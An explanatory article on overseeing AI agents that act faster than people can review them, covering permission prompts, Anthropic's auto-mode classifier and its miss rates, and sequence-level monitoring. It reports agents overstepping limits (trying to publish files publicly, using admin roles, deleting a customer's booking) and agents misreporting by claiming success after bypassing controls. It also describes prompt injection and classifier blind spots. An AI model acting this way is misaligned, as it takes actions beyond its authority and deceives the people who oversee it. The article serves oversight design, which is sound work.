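# Monitoring AI agents that act faster than people can check them

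## What does it mean for an AI agent to act faster than people can check it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, often over many steps without a person in between. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move data between systems. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, put the share of agents' tools that act directly (editing files, running code, executing financial transactions) at 65% in February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does, judging whether that was acceptable, and stepping in when it was not. Security teams have long done this for employees and ordinary software, but with agents they run short of time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies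 co-wrote, describes processes that "can outpace human monitoring capability", so malicious behaviour and errors may go unnoticed.

Anthropic (2026), which sells agents, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March that the term "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic was replying to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools for a range of "discretionary actions". Agents are hard to monitor because they have discretion over what they do.

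### How an agent works and what it can reach

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. The agent can look up accounts, answer customers and issue refunds of up to 100 euros without approval. Larger refunds go to an employee. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The scaffolding sends the model this message and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run one of them, such as an account lookup with the customer's number. The scaffolding runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the order history, and the loop repeats for a refund of 40 euros and a reply to the customer. Each request is a tool call, or action. The loop ends when the model makes no further request.

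A trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent did in one task, including the results it received. (NIST uses the word only for the sequence of actions, but the results matter because the agent uses them to pick its next step.) Even the company that supplies a model may not have the trajectories of agents built on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined individual tool calls by customers' agents because the company had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. Software engineering made up nearly half of those calls, and customer service no more than a few percent.

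A fixed script could issue refunds too. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for NIST, that companies have run code of that kind for well over a decade. But a programmer writes a script's branches in advance, so anyone who can read code can inspect them before the script runs, whereas an agent chooses its steps while it runs. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its surroundings change. Testing an agent beforehand therefore covers less of what it will later do than testing a script does.

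Employees also choose their own steps, but they already know many unwritten limits. An agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted", as Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, put it in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. The shop doesn't have to tell a new hire not to refund a customer just to end a tiresome conversation, but it should probably tell an agent.

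To do any of this, the agent has to log in somewhere. The account, key or token that software logs in with is called a non-human identity. Routine software has these too, and Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives the examples of a service account that runs a scheduled backup and an integration that exchanges data between two applications. Many agents also hold delegated permission, which is access that an agent uses on behalf of a person or another agent. Anthropic considers it an unsolved problem whether an agent's credentials carry over when it hands a task to a second agent, which then calls a third.

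At the shop, the agent logs in under an account that can open any customer's record, though it needs only one of them for a given ticket. A narrower account would help, but an agent that serves whoever writes in needs broad access of some kind. That access lets it do a lot of harm through actions that its permissions allow but nobody asked for.

### The arithmetic of review

An agent acts faster than people can check it once reading its actions takes more hours than the reviewers have. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured. Say the shop runs 20 agents, each takes 300 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 10 seconds to read one action:

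20 agents × 300 actions × 10 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours

Reviewing one hour of the 20 agents' work would take 17 hours. One reviewer working without pause can check 360 actions an hour, slightly more than a single agent produces. If that reviewer had to approve every action before it ran, the 20 agents would slow to a total of 360 actions an hour, 6% of their former pace. If the reviewer read the log afterwards instead, the unread part would grow by 5,640 actions an hour.

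The rate is plausible, though a real support desk could be well below it. Anthropic describes agents that take hundreds of actions in a session. Ten seconds per action looks optimistic, because a reviewer can read "refund, 85 euros, customer 4471" in that time but can't open the ticket and find out whether the customer had a broken lamp. At a minute per action, reviewing the same hour of work would take 100 hours.

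People can check only the risky actions, which works best when those are rare. If one action in twenty is a refund, the shop has 300 refunds an hour to check, and one person spending ten seconds on each can do that in 50 minutes. In Anthropic's sample of roughly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude. However, Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and a support agent sends those all day. Even a reply that involves no refund can do harm if it contains another customer's home address. Having time to read each action also doesn't guarantee that a person will pay attention to it. In a test that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) draws on, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, though the post promotes an automated replacement for manual approval.

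Slow review is a bigger problem when an agent can do harm before anyone checks its actions. Detecting harm means noticing that it has happened or is under way, while containing it means limiting or stopping it through caps, pauses, withdrawn access and reversal. In its July guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks for both, listing alerts and logs alongside mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. A safeguard can easily do one without the other. The shop's 100-euro limit caps the size of each refund without detecting anything. An alert that reaches the security team at the end of the day detects harm, but the money may be gone by then.

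In a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, just over half of the respondents said the second half, from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair, typically took them at least four hours, Help Net Security reported. The figure covers anomalies of every kind, not only those involving agents. In four hours the shop's 20 agents take 24,000 actions. A team can pause an agent long before finding out what went wrong, and should do so because the cause can be hard to find.

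### Four causes of the same log entry

At 14:02, the shop's payment log records that the support agent's account issued an 85-euro refund to customer 4471 and that the payment system accepted it. If the refund was wrong, at least four different things could have happened, and the log entry would be the same in each case.

Somebody may have stolen the agent's credentials and issued the refund without the agent's involvement. Agents identify themselves with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate says thieves get these when organisations never change them, share them across several agents or protect them badly. In one of its scenarios, an attacker uses a compromised tool to gain a procurement agent's privileges and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the audit logs "appear legitimate".

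The agent may also have read something that misled it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that an agent will process, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the user never sees them. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. A support desk is vulnerable to this because it has to read messages from strangers. Customer 4471 might have attached a "returns form" whose small print tells the agent to refund 85 euros.

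Third, an agent may overstep without any attacker, technically reaching its goal by a route nobody meant to allow. The shop's agent, told to resolve complaints quickly, might refund a customer who had only asked for a delivery date. Researchers call this specification gaming when the route satisfies the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. Anthropic describes cases from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only billing access, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both actions. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report of a gym-booking assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

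Finally, the instruction or configuration may be faulty. For example, an employee might write a refund policy that covers all lamps when only one model was defective, and the agent would correctly apply it to customer 4471 and every other lamp owner.

A single incident can have more than one of these causes. In a support-desk scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up and never checks it again. An attacker compromises the component, uses the stale permissions to call account-management functions, and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This incident involves both a break-in and a configuration flaw. It can also be unclear whether an agent overstepped or received a faulty instruction. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month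 and all emails from a specific person", and the agent deletes both sets when the user wanted only the overlap. Anthropic presents this as the agent's misreading, but one could equally say that the agent did what the sentence asks.

Anthropic also argues that NIST's existing frameworks have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still causes harm, because they define a security incident as something done "without lawful authority". This seems right about the incident definition but a little too strong about NIST as a whole. NIST's request for information lists uncompromised models that game their specifications as a risk, but only where they threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data, a condition that an unwarranted refund does not clearly meet.

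The distinctions matter in practice because each cause needs its own repair. A new key does nothing about a bad policy, and a corrected policy leaves a thief with a working key. For the 85-euro refund, an investigator might look for the following:

| Cause | Possible evidence beyond the log entry | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The request came from a machine that does not run the agent, and no model output preceded it | Withdraw the key and issue a new one |
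| Prompt injection | The ticket or a tool result contains text that reads as an instruction to refund | Isolate the text and search other tickets for it |
| Overstepping | The agent issued the refund, but neither the customer nor the policy called for one | Narrow the tool or restate the goal |
| Faulty instruction or configuration | The refund follows from the written policy, and similar tickets show the same pattern | Correct the policy and review every refund made under it |

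### Action and intent

The payment log contains none of the evidence in the middle column because the payment system receives the account, amount and time of a refund, but not its purpose. Help Net Security makes the same point about files. A record shows that an agent opened a file, while the agent's assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to.

Booth and colleagues leave open how agents might record "their actions and intent" in a verifiable, tamper-proof manner. A tamper-proof record would show that nobody had altered the agent's explanation afterwards, but the explanation could still be false. It is more output from the same model, and an agent that has followed an injected instruction may well write that policy required the refund. Cragg told ITPro that agents sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that everything went fine, and he advises companies never to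 use an agent's own account as the record. Stated intentions seem best treated as claims to test, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends flagging discrepancies between them and the agent's observed behaviour.

The term "verifying intent" overstates what companies do in practice. A company can compare an agent's actions with its assignment, its permissions and the outcome, but this doesn't reveal a motive inside the model.

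The assignment is the most informative of these when it is specific. If customer 4471 asked when the lamp would arrive, a refund does not fit the assignment, whatever the agent wrote about it. If the assignment was "keep customers satisfied", almost anything fits. If the instruction is wrong, comparing the action with it shows no problem, because the agent did exactly what somebody told it to do.

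Checking an entry against permissions is easier to automate but less conclusive. The 85 euros are under the limit and the account has the right to issue refunds, so the entry passes whichever of the four causes produced it. Anthropic describes a similar case in which an agent without access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it has permission to read. A permission check is more useful when it covers the person behind the request as well as the agent. A request from customer 4471 would then fail if it concerned someone else's orders.

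The outcome is the state of the world after the agent has acted, such as whether the money went back to the card that paid for the lamp and whether the warehouse received a broken lamp. Cragg advises checking outcomes against logs that the agent cannot alter. This check can expose even the faulty policy, provided somebody knows what the right result would have been, but it comes last, after the refund has gone out.

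All of it also needs a person or program to do the comparing. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro about this year's agent break-ins, "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". Korman has a product to sell, but the timing supports his point, because a person will need more than ten seconds to open the ticket, check the account and look up the warehouse record.

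## Can people oversee agents by approving each action?

Per-action approval is a check, by a person or a program, that allows or refuses one action before it runs. Many products that run agents ask the user to do this check, although doing it properly takes longer than most users will spend. People stop some harmful actions this way but miss many, and in a test with more than a thousand people, they missed most of them.

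### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long relied on permission prompts by default. When the model requests a tool call that would run a command or change a file, the scaffolding shows the call to the user and runs it only if the user allows it. If the user refuses, the model has to choose another step.

Users can also give permission in advance. An allow-rule lets through every action of a certain kind, such as running a code formatter. Claude Code also has a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.

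A prompt shows the next action, which is often not enough to judge it by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because few people write one when nothing has gone wrong.

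### The planted commands

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

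The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that approves or blocks each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the command late may have included more people who were careless from the start.

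Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped little. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Together the two would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, though a more attentive person would catch more.

### What users approve in practice

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review the prompts, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The experiment is better evidence because the vendor knew which command the testers should have refused.

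Claude can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. So users do push back on some of what an agent shows them. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes what the agent intends to achieve, which users can compare with what they wanted. A shell command comes in the middle of other work, and users need to know what it does to judge it.

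However, many users probably reject plans because they want a different design rather than because they spotted a danger, and the agent then easily revises the plan. Nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many users would notice, so the 39% shows only that people engage with plans. It seems reasonable to expect some safety benefit from that, but its size is unknown. An agent may also depart from the plan the user approved.

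*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports this. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working was that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly for whether the agent is doing the right job, and they can judge that better from a plan than from a single command.

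Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command outright. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

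In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they suggest that reviewing code and reviewing actions are separate habits. Code review can also miss what an agent did, since an agent can read a password file without leaving any trace in the code.

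### How far the experiment carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results in a post announcing that automatic review would become the default. It therefore had a reason to choose a test that makes manual approval look bad, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had no code to lose, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. This gave them less reason to read closely than a developer whose production database could be damaged by a single command. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real threats are often subtler. It's hard to say which of these effects is larger.

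In two smaller experiments, neither run by a company that sells agents, people did much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

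| Test | Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested actions shown | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, restrictions, history and combined effect | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

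The tests differ in too many ways to single out one cause, but the rarity of harmful actions probably matters. Someone who sees a harmful request every second or third time keeps looking for the next one, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, and most users presumably see harmful requests even less often. The smaller tests therefore seem to show how well people can do when they are alert and the session is short.

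Anthropic's test provides little evidence about harm that builds up over several individually acceptable steps, because the planted command was dangerous in itself. A classifier that recognises such commands may do much worse when no single command reveals the harm. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, two thirds of the unsafe requests broke the user's restrictions only in combination with earlier steps. Volunteers who saw the restrictions, the history and the combined effect still approved requests of this kind in 22 of 80 decisions, compared with 7 of 40 for requests that were recognisably wrong on their own.

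Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

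Users in this comparison chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. A bigger problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Anthropic doesn't give the counts, but suppose each mode produced 10 seriously harmful sessions, and the pipeline flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, perhaps because it reacted to harmless actions that the classifier had blocked. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, despite equal harm. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence to it.

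### How the automatic classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, the system built around the classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that checks each action before it runs. Auto mode disables allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, since the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the check.

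The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the tool results because injected instructions would arrive through them. The classifier must decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies, so auto mode would block the deletion.

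The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
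|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more harm through. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the shop in the earlier example would have 24 of its 6,000 actions an hour wrongly blocked. Auto mode makes this manageable by sending each refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user.

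The 17% is based on about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent.

This weakness was pronounced in a test that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately vague, then judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did judge, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and ordinary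 work contains fewer ambiguous requests. Even so, a company can infer little from an 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands about how the classifier will handle an unclear instruction.

Some of the strengthening followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because Anthropic could tune the classifier on the shared attacks. Apollo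 also has an interest in the result, since it is building a monitoring tool for coding agents, which it presents in *From Research to Product*.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that automatic review beats asking people to confirm every few steps. He objects that 11% of the planted commands still got through. This matters most when someone is attacking, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance, three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. (Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a command that fails once may well fail every time.)

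Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. The company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test mostly measures how well the models themselves resist. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a third-party software package's instructions to fetch some files with a second package, which steals data. The command looks like ordinary set-up work. He would prefer to run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm.

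Despite such doubts, automatic review is replacing approval prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, though unattended runs still started in manual mode. Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar reviewer, and the company reports that users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats that use it.

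### Why attention runs out

A person who approves each action has to spot the occasional dangerous command among many harmless ones. This resembles the task in experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported its rare double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline that researchers call the vigilance decrement.

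Prompts also lose their effect with repetition, which researchers call habituation. Hossain and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. But how well a warning works also depends strongly on its design. Permission prompts tend to look alike, whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes them.

A third problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that this bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. Agents may make it worse because their output is fluent and usually right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects,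 and those who missed the defects were often highly confident.

Better displays of an agent's steps don't necessarily help people oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display that made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. Watching an agent live is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

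Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe if the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, not by studying real people, but Anthropic's figures show how it could happen. A tired reviewer who sees every action might catch only 5% of the harmful ones. A less tired reviewer who is asked less often, and so sees only half of the harmful actions but catches 17% of those, stops 8.5% of the total, which is still poor but better.

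### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

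High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally count. A coding assistant or the shop's refund agent normally would not. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover.

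Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could use permission prompts as one of several oversight measures. If reviewers refuse only one dangerous command in seven, prompts alone seem a weak way to meet the standard of effective oversight, though courts can't rule on this until the duties apply.

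The request for awareness seems the least promising part. Parasuraman and Manzey's review is one reason for doubt, and a survey by Wu and colleagues is another. In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about such problems probably doesn't make people careless, but it didn't stop most of these developers from approving actions without close review.

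### Which approvals are worth asking for

Asking a person for approval is worthwhile when such requests are rare, a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and the person can tell from the request which answer is right. Few actions meet all three conditions. Irreversible steps are the clearest candidates, and they made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in the Anthropic sample described earlier. Plans are also good candidates, because one decision covers many actions and people do object to them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends showing the person a plan before consequential work begins and asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

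Some existing systems require human approval only for certain actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs. They can read logs and documentation freely, but they always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers whom Anthropic chose to feature. They are hardly typical, but even these enthusiasts kept some manual checks. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

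The request should also contain what the person needs to decide. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description and 43% when they saw the exact details of the call. With the user's original restrictions and a full log added, they approved 32.5%. They approved the fewest, 24%, when the request used the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. That last drop could be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55% is large. Written this way, the request to refund customer 4471 would show that the customer had only asked for a delivery date and that the agent is proposing to refund 85 euros.

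Such prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best version, compared with 16 with the short description. At 33 seconds each, approving all 300 refunds an hour would take nearly three hours of work, so the shop would need three reviewers instead of the one it would need at the earlier estimate of ten seconds per refund. It would do better to ask for approval only when refunds are large or don't match the ticket, and to rely on automatic checks and spending caps for the rest.

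Some decisions are better made once, in advance. Yan had 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The two groups saw different mixes of requests, so the rules may not have caused the difference. No task that day required the agent to read private data, so "never" would have blocked every attempt without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

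People can approve an overreaching action even after a model has correctly flagged it. In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the actions first and passed all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants in every group said they felt in control. If a company knows it never wants a certain action, it should therefore block that action rather than ask a person to approve it.

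## How can a harmful outcome come from steps that each look acceptable?

Many harms consist of actions that a company usually wants its agent to take, so it can't simply block them. The shop's agent is supposed to refund 95 euros for a broken 95-euro lamp, and the refund is under the 100-euro limit. If the agent issues 60 such refunds to customers who weren't owed one, the shop loses 5,700 euros, and no single entry in the payment log looks unusual.

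### Action rules and sequence properties

A per-action rule allows or refuses one proposed action at a time. The decision can depend on anything in the request, such as the tool, the amount or the recipient, but not on earlier actions, so a run passes if each of its actions passes.

A per-action rule checks each action on its own, so if it allows an action once, it allows it any number of times. If it allows two actions, it allows them in either order and in the same run. Such a rule therefore can't limit a total, require an order or forbid a combination. Checking for these takes sequence-level monitoring, which means judging a series of actions together, against the task or against rules that span several steps.

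In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) write the general rule as a function of the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next action, and facts that the company keeps about all its agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the identity and the type of action. Under ordinary access control, an agent with permission to read a database and to send email can send the database's contents to an outsider, even though each permission has innocent uses. The paper has ties to a company, Kyvvu, and reports no experiments, but this part of its argument is logical and doesn't need them.

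A destination is a less clear case, because a rule that checks each action separately can check an email's recipient. But the recipient is often acceptable for some contents and not for others, and the contents come from earlier steps. *SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate software through its screens, focuses on an extreme version in which the user's request and every screen are harmless but the completed task does harm. Ordering a cake with nuts for a colleague whose allergy appears only in another application would fit this definition.

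### Sixty refunds of 95 euros

A rule that checks only the amount of each refund must treat a refund for a broken 95-euro lamp the same way as each of the 60 unwarranted refunds. Allowing 95 euros lets all 60 through, and refusing it means the customer with the broken lamp gets nothing. Lowering the limit to 50 euros is worse, because it blocks her refund while 114 refunds of 50 euros still add up to 5,700 euros. A reviewer who opened every ticket might catch the unwarranted refunds, but the shop doesn't have time for that.

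A rule that keeps a running total needs to store only one number. The monitor resets the total to zero at the start of each hour and allows a refund only if adding it would keep the total within a limit. In the earlier example, each of the shop's agents issued about 15 refunds an hour. If these average 40 euros, they come to 600 euros, well below a limit of 1,500. If the bad run starts at the beginning of an hour, the monitor allows 15 refunds, worth 1,425 euros, and refuses the next one because it would bring the total to 1,520. The shop loses a quarter of what it would have lost without the limit.

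Whether a limit catches bad refunds depends on what it adds up and over what period. At eight an hour, the 60 refunds would stay under the limit even on top of the agent's normal work. A daily limit could catch them, but it would have to be high enough to allow for a busy day. If the shop's 20 agents issued three bad refunds each, only a total across all the agents would show the problem.

A limit on the running total can also block legitimate refunds. If the shop recalled a defective 95-euro lamp, 60 genuine refunds would add up to the same total as the bad run, and the monitor would refuse any that went past the limit. But recalls are rare, and a manager can raise the limit for the day, whereas capping each refund below 95 euros would block legitimate refunds all year.

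Commercial products offer both kinds of rule. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a policy lets a refund agent process refunds of less than 500 dollars. AWS checks each request against such policies before the tool runs, and this policy alone would allow all 60 refunds. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to payment cards for AI agents, describes spending limits per transaction or over a rolling period. Its sample card allows 100 dollars per purchase and 1,000 dollars a month, so an agent making 100-dollar purchases would have to stop after ten.

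### Older cases of the same problem

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents existed. US banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, but a customer who deposits 9,000 dollars on each of five days stays under the threshold every time. American law therefore makes it a crime, called structuring, to split up transactions to avoid the report. A prosecutor has to show the pattern of deposits and the purpose behind it, because no single deposit is the offence.

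Harm can also come from letting one person do every step of a process, which accountants guard against with separation of duties. One employee orders goods, another confirms the delivery, and a third pays the invoice. Each step is routine, but a person who can do all three can pay a supplier that doesn't exist. A company can give each employee a fixed role, which ordinary permissions enforce well. A more flexible version lets anyone do any step, but never two steps of the same purchase, so the system has to record who did the earlier ones. A company that hands the whole purchasing process to one AI agent removes the separation, possibly without noticing.

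Records can also become sensitive when someone combines them. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching his birth date, sex and postcode in a public voter list to supposedly anonymous hospital data. The agent in the earlier example similarly worked out salaries by combining budgets and offer letters.

Financial firms use a rule called the Chinese Wall to restrict which confidential files an analyst can see in combination. An analyst may start with any client, but after seeing one company's files may not open a competitor's. Kaptein and colleagues describe how two AI agents could breach a similar barrier. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside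 the restricted deal data. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a monitor would have to follow both to notice the breach.

### What a monitor with memory can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a step that would break the rule. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states for this. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every step, and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on it allows everything except sending. The running total for refunds works the same way, except that the monitor keeps track of a number instead of switching between two states.

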